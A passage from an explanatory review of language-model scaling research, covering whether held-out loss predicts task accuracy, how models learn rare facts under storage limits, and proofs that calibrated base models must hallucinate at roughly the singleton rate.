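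They also showed that the choice of held-out text can reverse a comparison between training sets. They compared models trained on C4, a collection of filtered English web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader mixture. The RedPajama models did better on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, than C4 models with the same loss on web pages from C4. But when loss was measured on computer code instead, the C4 models did better at equal loss, even though the models and their answers were the same. This is probably because RedPajama contains a lot of code and C4 very little. A model trained on C4 has to be very good at everything else before it can match a RedPajama model's loss on code, so it scores higher on CoQA when the two have equal loss.

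Lourie and colleagues used only existing results, and they acknowledge that they may have missed biases shared by the two projects. They also limit their conclusion to current practice, since better measurement could make more tasks predictable.

### Keeping the training text the same

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, looked for the causes of these differences by changing one thing at a time. For more than 6,000 checkpoints, they plotted loss on general text against loss on the correct answers to test questions. Changing the training text moved the curve a lot. Models trained on the same text lay on almost the same curve whatever their size, context length or optimizer settings, and even replacing the transformer with Mamba, a very different network design, hardly moved it.

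The table shows three of their models, which had the same design and 417 million parameters, each trained on about 8 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages that a classifier rated as educational, and the Pile is a mixture that includes academic papers and code. Lower numbers are better.

| Training text | Average loss on general text | Average loss on correct answers | MMLU answers | HellaSwag answers |
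|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.02 |
| C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 2.95 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 | 3.26 |

The models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same loss on general text, but the C4 model is far worse at predicting answers to exam questions and slightly better at continuing everyday scenes. The Pile model has the lowest loss on general text, but it predicts answers worse on average than the FineWeb-Edu model and is not the best of the three for exams. Its loss on general text is lower partly because a fifth of the test text came from the Pile.

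These results concern the probability of the correct answer, which can rise without accuracy improving. Suppose a model's probability for the correct answer rises from 0.1 to 0.3, while its probability for the most likely wrong answer rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The loss on the correct answer falls by 1.10, but the model is still wrong if it gives its most probable answer. Something like this happened with Mamba on a set of hard science questions, where loss fell along the expected curve but accuracy never rose above chance.

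Lourie and Cho, two of the three researchers behind the 39% figure, returned to the disagreement with colleagues at Meta in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They accept both that a model's score often can't be predicted from its loss and that two models trained on the same text, with the same loss, will have about the same abilities. They checked the second finding on two versions of the transformer that differ in where they place certain layers. On tasks easy enough for small models, such as basic science questions, the scores of both versions followed a single trend. They therefore recommend loss for comparing model designs but not datasets, because the relationship between loss and scores doesn't hold when the data changes.

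This partly supports the second premise, but the claim that models with equal loss have equal ability is weaker than the claim that models with lower loss have greater ability. On a task with inverse scaling, two models with the same loss could be equally bad, and both could get worse as the loss fell. The condition that the data stay the same also seriously limits an argument about adding data. It is met when a developer trains for longer on fresh text from the same sources in the same proportions, but not when the developer runs short of such text and adds code, translated pages or machine-written textbooks.

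### How an average can hide the facts

A model's probability of giving a particular answer depends on its loss on that answer's tokens. The held-out loss is an average over those tokens and many others.

Suppose that 1% of tokens state facts, such as a date or the name of a capital, and that further training raises the model's probability for these tokens from 0.2 to 0.8. The loss on each of them falls by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.386, but the average loss falls by only 0.01 × 1.386, or 0.014. If the model sampled its answers according to these probabilities, its accuracy would rise from 20% to 80%.

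Now suppose the model learns no facts but gets slightly better at predicting everything else, such as punctuation, common phrases and the tone of a product review. To lower the average loss by the same 0.014, it only needs to multiply its probability for each of the other tokens by 1.014, for example from 0.500 to 0.507. Its held-out loss would match that of the model that learned the facts, but its answers to factual questions would be no better than before.

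The fall of about 0.02 from doubling Chinchilla's data could come with a huge improvement in factual knowledge, no improvement, or even a decline. For example, if the model's probability for the factual tokens dropped from 0.8 back to 0.2 while its loss on all the others fell by 0.03, its average loss would still fall by 0.016.

Knowledge and style seem to improve together when the mixture of training text stays the same. Du and colleagues found that a single loss, averaged over English and Chinese text, predicted scores in both languages, which suggests that the models were learning both at a similar pace. That would explain why loss predicts scores so well in their experiments. Changing the mixture changes how much each kind of learning helps a model predict the text. Exam knowledge helps more with predicting educational pages than ordinary web pages, which fits the gap on MMLU between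 the FineWeb-Edu and C4 models.

### Giving some tokens more weight

A weighted average of token losses should predict accuracy better if the trouble is that the plain average treats every token equally. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, first confirmed the problem by training two series of models on the same sources in different proportions. With equal compute, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag and on BBH, a set of reasoning problems. The researchers then trained a small network to give each token in 550 sample texts a weight for a particular task, so that the weighted loss matched the known scores of existing models. In a puzzle about people swapping coloured balls, the network gave the most weight to tokens that a model could predict only by keeping track of the swaps.

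They fitted the weights mostly on smaller models and tested them on larger ones, such as Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B. The typical (root-mean-square) error in predicting MMLU scores was about 4 percentage points, compared with 15 for the plain average. For arithmetic problems, it was 8 points, compared with 27. The plain average did slightly better on HellaSwag, perhaps because predicting how an everyday scene continues is close to predicting ordinary text.

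A simpler remedy would be to use only the correct answers, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did. Ge and colleagues also tried this, but it did worse than the plain average on all six tests. They suspect that the training data influences how a model phrases its answers, so a model can be capable of answering correctly but give a low probability to the exact wording in the test. This matters less when all the models have trained on the same text.

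Weighting shows that the losses on individual tokens contain much of the information that the average discards. It doesn't make the average a better guide, because a developer needs task scores from many models to find the weights. The method also hasn't been tested on open-ended answers, where a model has the most opportunity to make false statements. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a related method, a neural network that predicts a model's future accuracy from its past scores and its losses on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve.

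In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tested whether loss is useful for comparing models as a customer might. They ranked 18 reasoning models from six families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, by their loss on ordinary web text. The rank correlation with the models' scores on six hard tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming was only 0.36. They then had each model read worked solutions by stronger models, and recorded measures such as how often the solution's next token was among the model's top five guesses. A combination of these measures reached a correlation of 0.81 on tests that they had not used to choose the combination. Measuring loss on more relevant text was not enough, since loss on the worked solutions, weighted by the stronger model's own probabilities, had a correlation of only 0.33.

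These models differed in size, training text and post-training, so it isn't surprising that loss did badly. Post-training alone can change which of two models is ahead. A second experiment removed most of those differences by following a single model, OLMo 3 7B, through its pretraining. Patel and colleagues used its results from the first 80,000 steps to predict its accuracy after 1.4 million steps. On average over ten tests, predictions from the loss were off by 5.9 percentage points, those from a count of training steps by 5.5, and those from the worked solutions by 2.4. Predictions from the loss were almost perfect for the easier of two sets of school science questions but off by 13 points for the harder set. The experiment covered only one model, and it tested the size of the gains rather than their direction.

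Some researchers now leave loss out of their forecasts. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) proposes a formula that predicts accuracy directly from training compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) examines what score developers can expect to reach after post-training for a given amount of pretraining compute. Such forecasts may be more useful to someone planning a training run. However, compute depends on both model size and the amount of training text, so an accurate forecast from compute doesn't show that the additional text produced the gain.

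### When lower loss brings no gain

Even the lowest possible loss doesn't guarantee good results on every kind of task. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) created artificial languages whose rules they knew exactly, so they could calculate the minimum loss. They trained models to fill in missing words until the loss was close to that minimum. They then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity to test how much the model had learned about the sentences' hidden structure.

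Larger models were 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points more accurate on tasks than smaller models with almost the same loss, depending on the language. Models also kept getting more accurate after their loss had stopped falling. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to predict words normally while making its internal activity less useful for other tasks. Its loss was 3.206, against 3.204 for an ordinary model, but its accuracy on one test was 42.3%, against 49.2%. A lookup table containing the exact probability of every missing word had the lowest possible loss, but its accuracy on the same test was only 39.7%.

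The lookup table shows that a model can predict text well without organizing knowledge in a usable form, although ordinary training usually produces both. The effect of model size seems to conflict with the results of Du and Mayilvahanan, who found that size made no difference at equal loss. But Liu and colleagues saw the effect most clearly near the minimum loss, which they note is currently hard to reach on real text. They also tested classifiers built on the models, whereas a chatbot answers by predicting tokens, so its answers depend more directly on its loss.

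Chemistry offers a check outside ordinary language. Chemists can write a molecule as a string of symbols, and a model can learn to fill in missing symbols just as it would missing words. Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, trained such models and tested them on 36 tasks, such as predicting whether a molecule acts against HIV. They varied model size, the amount of data and training time separately. The loss fell steadily in all three cases, but the task results did not improve to match:

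- Larger models usually did better.
- More data helped up to about 2.7 billion tokens. At 5.3 billion, the gains had shrunk and some results were worse.
- Longer training soon stopped helping. When the researchers froze the model and trained only a simple classifier on top, results on 26 of the 36 tasks tended to get worse as the loss fell.

Sagawa and Kojima suggest that results declined because the models became too specialized in filling in symbols. Unfamiliar molecules can't easily explain the decline, because the models also got steadily better at filling in symbols for the molecules in the tests. Repeated data can't easily explain it either, since results peaked before the models had finished their first pass through the data.

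The model's small size is another possible cause. The experiments on data and training time used a model with only 4.9 million parameters. Training on 42.4 billion tokens gave it about 8,700 tokens per parameter, far more than is common for language models, and a larger model might have gone on improving. The tasks are also further from the training text than most questions people ask a chatbot. A string of atoms doesn't state whether the molecule acts against HIV, whereas many web pages name the capital of Mongolia.

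## Which facts a model learns as data and size grow

A model will almost certainly learn the capital of Mongolia, which thousands of web pages mention, but it may not learn the birthplace of a minor poet who appears on only three. The second premise, that lower loss brings higher accuracy, is therefore more reliable for common facts than for rare ones, which are the majority.

### The long tail

When researchers rank subjects by how often people write about them, the frequency falls roughly as a power of the rank. Smith and colleagues estimated that power at 1.23 from an index of scholarly work. At that rate, the thousandth most common subject comes up about 4,900 times less often than the most common one. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) review research on the "long tail" of rarely mentioned subjects and describe models' persistent failures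 on them, even though scaling has improved average performance.

The effect was already clear in models from 2022. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents relevant to each of thousands of trivia questions. For a question about the city where Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents, and over 55% when there were around 10,000. The count is rough, because a document can mention both names without stating the fact. When the researchers checked 300 documents by hand, a third contained enough information to answer the question.

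The rare questions weren't simply harder. People given the background text did best on the rarest ones, and models also did much better on these when given a relevant passage. To test whether training on relevant documents causes a model to know the answers, Kandpal and colleagues deleted all such documents for a sample of questions and trained a new 4.8-billion-parameter model on the remaining text. On questions that had originally had many relevant documents, this model was much less accurate than one trained on the full text.

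BLOOM's accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points as the number of relevant documents grew a thousandfold, or about 10 points for each factor of ten. If the number of relevant documents grew in proportion to the training data, doubling the data would raise accuracy by about 3 points, and five times as much data would raise it by about 7. Kandpal and colleagues concluded that collecting more text would help only a little. They didn't expect new sources to help much either, since facts that were common in one large text collection were usually common in the others.

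Larger models did better on rare facts, but the gains were slow. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of its size. If that trend continued, a model would need over 10^18 parameters to match human accuracy, more than five million times as many as the largest BLOOM.

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) were even less hopeful about scale in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. They wrote 14,000 questions, called PopQA, and measured each subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. Nearly all the benefit of size was on questions about popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and a version of GPT-3 scored 19%.

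Newer models have made some progress on less popular facts. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) gave the same questions to the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families. For each model, they found the popularity above which it answered 60% of questions correctly. This threshold generally fell as models within a family got larger.

### A scaling law for recall

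Smith and colleagues combined model size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and received 8,913. An automated service compared each reference's title, authors, year, publisher and identifier with public databases and subtracted points for contradictions. The researchers multiplied this score by a relevance rating, so a correct and relevant reference scored 1 and an invented one scored about 0. The prompt asked for only a list, which left the models little opportunity to express doubt.

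One of the researchers co-founded the checking service, so the others tested it against human judgement. It missed about 11% of real references but never passed a fake one.

The researchers couldn't see the models' training data. They estimated how well it covered each topic from the number of works in OpenAlex, a public index of research, which ranged from 8.6 million on energy to 32 on preventing school dropout in rural areas. For 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the best fit was:

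quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of works on the topic. σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The formula explained 60% of the variance in quality. Model size alone accounted for 42%, and topic frequency added 18%.

Within single model families, fits explained 74% to 94% of the variance, although each family had only three to six models. Differences in training probably account for much of the variance the formula doesn't explain. For example, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32 on average, while the same-sized Qwen3 8B scored 0.05.

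Straight-line fits describe the middle of the curve more simply. Quality rises by about 0.22 for every tenfold increase in parameters and by about 0.08 for every tenfold increase in works on the topic. If a model scores 0.50 on a topic with 10,000 works, a model ten times larger would score about 0.72 on that topic, while the original model would score about 0.58 on a topic with 100,000 works. For the original model to reach 0.72, the topic would need about 560 times as many works. The sigmoid is steeper near its midpoint and gives 0.81 for the larger model and 0.61 for the original model on the topic with 100,000 works.

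The kind of error also changed along the curve. Models at the bottom filled in templates. For example, eight of the nine political science references that Llama 3.2 1B gave were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Models in the middle often named a real paper but got a detail such as the year or journal wrong. Larger models also recalled more obscure work. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B.

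Even the best model had a large gap between common and rare topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on preventing rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimated that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the second topic. The constants printed in their paper give about 33 trillion instead, which is still about 20 times the size of V4 Pro.

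In their explanation, recalling a concept means picking out a signal from noise. A network represents each concept as a direction in a space with many dimensions. It has more concepts to store than dimensions, so the directions overlap, and retrieving one concept also picks up interference from others. For random directions in N dimensions, the typical overlap is about 1/√N, so a network with four times as many dimensions has half as much interference. A concept that appears more often in the training text has a stronger signal. The model recalls a concept when its signal is stronger than the interference, so a smaller model loses rare concepts first.

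This account rests on three assumptions, each of which is a power law:

- Signal strength grows with how often a concept appears in training.
- The number of usable dimensions grows with the number of parameters.
- The frequency of individual facts grows with the number of works on their topic.

Smith and colleagues could not test these separately, and they chose the sigmoid partly because it conveniently keeps scores between 0 and 1. They say their data are consistent with the account but do not claim to rule out others.

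The study also compared topics with one another, without giving any model more data. Common topics may differ from rare ones in other ways, such as having more famous papers for a model to choose from. More training text would increase coverage of many topics at once, and these would compete for space in the same model. The slope of 0.08 is therefore not a prediction of what a developer would gain from ten times as much text.

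### How much a model can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured storage capacity by training models on biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people, each with a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. Because the choices were random, a model could only memorize them, and the researchers knew exactly how much information the biographies contained. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options. Choosing one of 200 cities takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, and all the details about one person take about 48 bits, not counting the name.

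Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times in varied wording, and about 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures. The limit hardly depended on the network's design.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters could store the biographies of about 40 million people. If its training data contained 80 million biographies, it could learn at most half of them, and about a quarter if it saw each one only 100 times. Adding more people to the data would not increase the number of biographies it could learn.

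*How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports a similar limit for ordinary text: once a model is full, the total amount it memorizes stays constant as the dataset grows, so it memorizes less of each text. With still more data, the model replaces details of individual texts with general patterns. These patterns help it predict new text, so its held-out loss can fall while it remembers less about any particular document.

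Large models should have ample room for encyclopedic facts. Allen-Zhu and Li calculated that a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which they believe is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. But the web also contains huge numbers of details that few people will ask about, such as product serial numbers, and a model trained on it has to learn useful facts among them.

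### When added text crowds out facts

Fresh text can reduce a model's knowledge even if it contains nothing false. Allen-Zhu and Li showed this by training models on useful biographies mixed with seven times as much junk, drawn from the biographies of 100 million other people. The models never saw most of these people and could learn almost nothing about the rest, but trying to predict the junk still interfered with learning the useful facts. The table gives the useful knowledge that models stored, as a percentage of what they stored after 100 exposures with no junk.

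| Added text | Exposures to each useful fact | Useful knowledge stored |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million people | 100 | 5% |
| 100 million people | 300 | 33% |
| 100 million people | 600 | 67% |
| 100 million people | 1,000 | 77% |
| 1,000 people, repeated many times | 100 | 100% |
| 100 million people, with useful text marked | 100 | 50% |
| 100 million people, with useful text marked | 300 | 100% |

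At 100 exposures, adding the junk cut the useful knowledge the models stored by a factor of 20, even though they saw the same useful text as before. Even ten times as many exposures did not make up for the junk. Adding biographies of only 1,000 people did no harm, presumably because a model can memorize them early and then has nothing more to learn from them.

The remedy was to put a special token at the start of every useful biography. Developers could do much the same by starting each page with its website's name, such as wikipedia.org. A model can then learn on its own which sites contain facts worth storing. The damage in this experiment was probably unusually severe, because without the token the useful biographies looked just like the junk.

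Gu and colleagues trained models on a mix of similar biographies and real web pages, and found that recall could jump abruptly as the share of biographies rose. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of the facts when biographies made up 30% or less of its training text, but about 80% when they made up 40%. Longer training barely helped below the threshold. When biographies made up 20% of the text, a model with 70 million parameters still recalled almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times.

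They explain this as the result of minimizing loss with limited storage. Suppose a fact makes up a share f of the training text. Using one more bit of storage for it lowers the average loss by f, measured in bits. If the loss on web text falls with storage M as A/M^α, using that bit for web text in general would instead lower the loss by αA/M^(α+1). A model with the lowest possible loss will store the fact only if f is larger than this, so the threshold frequency is proportional to 1/M^(α+1).

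For biographies of varying frequency, the measured exponent was 1.15, close to the predicted 1.28. A model ten times larger can therefore learn facts that are about 14 times rarer. But if a developer adds more text in the same proportions, f stays the same, and a model that is already well trained learns no more of the facts below the threshold. In this setting, the model doesn't learn rare facts because it is trained to lower its loss.

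Removing some facts from the training data can therefore help a model learn more of them overall. Gu and colleagues kept the proportion of biographical text fixed but discarded 44% of the biographies, so that each remaining one appeared more often. Recall rose from near zero to about 40%, but it was still near zero when they discarded only 37.5%. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) cites other recent work in which pruning the training data helped models use limited memory. Restating facts more briefly can also help. When Gu and colleagues added one-line summaries to a set of Wikipedia biographies, models learned up to 20 times as many facts from the same amount of text.

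Popular facts can also interfere with rare ones that a model has already seen. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarizes research in which well-known facts suppressed lesser-known ones, and models hallucinated more often the more popular the well-known facts were.

### Training on facts alone

Hron and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, removed the competing web text and varied the number of facts directly. They used Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of three-part facts, such as a person, the words "date of birth" and a date. They trained models with 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters on 1%, 10% or all of their data, then gave the models the first two parts of a fact and had them complete the third. An answer counted as a hallucination if it matched no answer in the training data. The models could not abstain, so the hallucination rate was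 the share of all answers that were wrong.

Larger models and longer training reduced hallucination when the number of facts was fixed. Adding facts while keeping model size and the number of epochs fixed increased hallucination, even though the models also trained for more steps. The loss on the facts also rose, so higher loss still went with lower accuracy. The first premise failed because more data raised the loss.

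Reaching a low hallucination rate took a lot of compute. Even on the smallest dataset, with about 6.5 million facts, the largest and longest-trained model gave wrong answers 5% of the time about facts in its training data. Getting close to the lowest rate for a given size took at least 20 epochs. The best models were also about ten times larger than the Chinchilla rule recommends for that much data, so they needed about ten times as much compute.

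Lack of storage probably wasn't the main cause of the remaining errors. The model had about 250 parameters for each fact, enough to store 500 bits at Allen-Zhu and Li's rate of 2 bits per parameter. Many of the errors occurred because the model chose its answers partly at random. Setting it to favour its most probable answers reduced the hallucination rate to 1.5%. But many questions had several correct answers, such as a paper's authors, and with this setting the model gave fewer of them.

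No model's hallucination rate on facts it had not seen fell below 50%, and the rate began to rise after enough epochs of training. Many of these facts, such as birth dates, can't be worked out from other facts, so a model that has to answer can only guess. The researchers also trained separate detectors to find the wrong answers, and the remaining errors were harder to detect in larger and longer-trained models.

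Ordinary text differs from this database because it states many facts again and again. Hron and colleagues suspect that this repetition is why more text usually lowers the loss. Their result is therefore most relevant to additional text that introduces many new facts and rarely repeats them. (For facts that appear only once, there is also a proof that base models must make some errors.)

### Stored facts that a model cannot recall

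More recent evidence suggests that the strongest models store many rare facts but often fail to retrieve them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could usually supply it after reading the passage that led up to it. They counted it as recalled if the model could also answer four separate questions about it. Two of these questions reversed the fact, for example by asking which band played its first concert at a certain club instead of where the band first played.

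GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% of all the facts when they answered without reasoning, and still missed 11% to 12% with reasoning. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model had not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, but a growing share of the remaining failures involved facts that it had stored.

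Rare facts were much harder to recall than popular ones. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from the most-viewed fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 63% of the rare facts it had stored and 85% of the popular ones. Reasoning before answering raised recall by 20 percentage points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones.

These results complicate the capacity account, since making a model larger may not help much if it has already stored the fact. Part of the problem may be that the training text states the fact in too few ways. Allen-Zhu and Li found that when every biography used the same fixed sentences, models could memorize the details but answered almost no questions about them. The models could answer once the text stated the facts in many different ways. Rare facts appear in fewer wordings than common ones, so new text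 might help more by restating a fact already in the training data than by adding a new one.

Even the facts that Calderon and colleagues called rare appear in Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in training data, possibly more than once. A model is much less likely to store a fact that appears only on one local newspaper's website, so the high storage rates the researchers measured may not extend to such facts.

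## Why a well-trained base model still guesses

Some facts will be missing from the training text, however much of it a developer collects. A base model asked about one of these facts will usually make up an answer, and better training doesn't prevent this. Researchers have proved that a model that predicts its training text well must produce some false statements, even if every sentence in that text is true. Their proofs help show how far the third premise, that higher accuracy means fewer false statements, holds for a base model.

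### Predicting text and making statements

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example of a post about Alexa Wilkins having a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful, because people write many such posts. But a program that used the same probabilities to write its own posts would combine people, foods and days in plausible ways, and nearly all the lunches it described would never have happened. A language model uses one set of probabilities both to predict text and to write it, and pretraining rewards only prediction.

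Kalai and Vempala assumed ideal conditions. Each document contains at most one fact, all the facts are true, the world never changes, and there is no prompt to mislead the model. The facts are arbitrary, like birthdays, so nobody could work one out from the others. Under these conditions, they proved that a calibrated model makes false statements at a rate close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data.

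### From judging statements to generating them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, derived this result from a more general one. Their paper, which *Nature* published in April 2026, is a revised version of OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*. They showed that generating only valid statements is at least as hard as judging whether a statement is valid. The argument has three steps:

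1. Divide all plausible statements of some kind into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors.
2. Build a test in which half the statements come from the training text, which is all valid, and the other half are random picks from E.
3. Use the language model as the judge. It accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it.

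For any base model, the following then holds:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a statement the model generates is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of the test that the model judges wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors, which is usually tiny.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model generates statements that it would accept and how often such statements appear in the training text.

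The judge can go wrong by accepting an error or by rejecting a valid statement. Each possible error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. If the judge accepts one, the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice its share of the test.

Now suppose the judge rejects valid statements that make up a share m of the training text, and therefore m/2 of the test. A calibrated model must give a total probability of m to the statements the judge rejects. Little of this can go to valid statements, because there are at most |V| of them and each gets no more than 1/|E|, so the rest must go to errors. Adding the two cases gives the inequality.

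Suppose, for example, that a text mentions 1,000 people equally often, always with the right birthday, and a model was trained on the birthdays of 800 of them. There are 365,000 possible statements, 364,000 of them false. The model gives a probability of 0.001 to each birthday it was trained on and spreads the remaining 0.2 evenly over the 73,000 possible birthdays of the other 200 people. Each of these gets slightly less than 1/364,000, so the judge rejects them all, including the 200 true ones, which make up 10% of the test. The model is calibrated (δ = 0), so the inequality gives an error rate of at least 2 × 10% − 0.3%, or 19.7%. The actual rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or 19.9%.

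The inequality also covers errors that aren't caused by missing facts. A trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the previous two, can't predict whether "completely out of" should lead to "her mind" or "his mind" when the pronoun came earlier in the sentence. If both are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, and more training text won't help. Some of today's models miscount the letters in a word for a similar reason, since they process tokens instead of letters.

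### Facts that appear exactly once

A developer can estimate how common the missing facts are, even without being able to list them, by counting the facts that appear only once in a text. Suppose a text mentions people's birthdays a billion times, and 200 million people have their birthday mentioned only once. If we remove a mention at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text no longer contains that birthday. The next mention from the same source therefore has about a 20% chance of giving a birthday that isn't in the text. This method goes back to Alan Turing.

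A calibrated model writes about unfamiliar people as often as more text from the same sources would, so about 20% of the birthdays it states will be guesses, and only one guess in 365 will be right. The model may well have memorized the 200 million birthdays it saw once, but we can still use their number to estimate how many others are missing from the training text.

Kalai and colleagues proved that, with a probability of at least 99%,

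err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here err is the share of all responses that are false, and N is the number of training examples, each a question with a response. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the text answers exactly once, divided by N. |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to a question c, and min|E_c| is the smallest such number across all questions, which is 364 for birthdays. The term with N allows for chance variation in which examples the text included.

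With a billion examples, a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the two middle terms subtract about half a percentage point each, so the model must be wrong at least 19% of the time. With a million examples, the luck term would subtract 11.8 points, and the guaranteed minimum error rate would fall to about 8%.

No one could prove a much higher minimum error rate. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a simple calibrated learner that memorizes every answer it sees and guesses evenly among the possible answers to other questions. In the example with a billion mentions, its error rate would be at most about 20%.

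The bound fits some patterns, such as how rarely models get a country's capital wrong, since nearly all capitals appear many times in text. However, the bound doesn't explain why models so often invent scholarly references. Researchers list their publications on websites and CVs, and indexes copy them, so few should appear only once. Kalai and colleagues suggest that these errors come from how networks store information, which agrees with the evidence on limited capacity and interference between facts.

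### What the proof assumes

The argument rests on four claims:

1. Some facts follow no pattern.
2. The training text leaves out some of these facts.
3. Training a model to lower its loss makes it calibrated.
4. A calibrated model fills the gaps with guesses, which are nearly always false.

None of them requires errors in the training text. Such errors would give the model falsehoods to repeat as well as gaps to fill.

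Many facts follow patterns. A model that has learned arithmetic can state that 17 is less than 252,395 without having seen that sentence, and it has no statistical reason to get this wrong. Other facts are partly predictable, such as the lunch of someone who eats the same thing every day. Kalai and Vempala's bound weakens when some unseen statements are much more likely to be true than others, and they accept that the real world may allow lower error rates than their idealized one. A model that is better at finding patterns can therefore guess less, but this does not help with arbitrary facts such as a stranger's birthday.

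### Why lowering the loss leads to calibration

Suppose that, on some questions, a model gives its top answer a probability of 70% but is right only 60% of the time. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show that a miscalibrated model could easily lower its loss. If the model reduced its confidence to 60% and shared the difference among the other answers, its average loss would fall by 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.3), or about 0.023. Pretraining should make such an easy adjustment.

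The same reasoning applies to δ. Kalai and colleagues imagined multiplying the probability of every statement the model accepts by some factor, then rescaling so that the total is still 1. They showed that δ is the rate at which the loss changes as this factor moves away from 1. If δ isn't zero, a small adjustment to the factor in one direction or the other will lower the loss.

The loss also penalizes a refusal to guess. When a text gives an unfamiliar person's birthday, a model that spreads its probability evenly over the year has a loss of ln 365, or about 5.9, on the date. If it instead put 99.9% of its probability on saying it doesn't know and spread the other 0.1% evenly over the dates, its loss would be about 12.8.

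Nakkiran and colleagues tested base models from four families, with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. When the models answered in a word or a sentence, this confidence closely matched their accuracy. The confidence was no longer reliable when the models reasoned step by step before answering, perhaps because a model can't predict in advance which answer its reasoning will produce. The researchers have proved only part of their explanation for why this calibration emerges, but the measurements support it.

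Giving up calibration would not be enough to avoid errors. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved a similar bound for any model that produces statements it has not seen in training, calibrated or not. If possible unseen statements outnumber true ones by 10,000 to 1, and nothing distinguishes the true ones, then with 99% probability at least 99% of the unseen statements the model produces will be false. They conclude that more data can't eliminate hallucination in such a model. More data can still reduce hallucination if the model then produces fewer unseen statements.

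### Models that can say they don't know

The singleton bound still holds when a base model can abstain. Kalai and colleagues count "I don't know" as a valid response and allow the training text to contain many examples of it. But a calibrated base model abstains about as often as the text does. If the text answers 90% of birthday questions with a date and the rest with "I don't know", the model will still give a date for most unfamiliar people. A model that always abstained would make no errors, but its δ would be 0.9, so the bound would not apply.

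Adding more admissions of ignorance to the training text therefore won't solve the problem unless they appear on exactly the questions the model can't answer. Ordinary writing doesn't follow that pattern, because people who don't know someone's birthday seldom say so.

The third premise holds for a base model of this kind, because the text fixes how often it abstains. Suppose it gives dates for 90% of questions, and of all its responses, 70% are right and 20% are wrong. If it learned half of the birthdays it didn't know, 80% would be right and 10% wrong.

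### What more data does to the singleton rate

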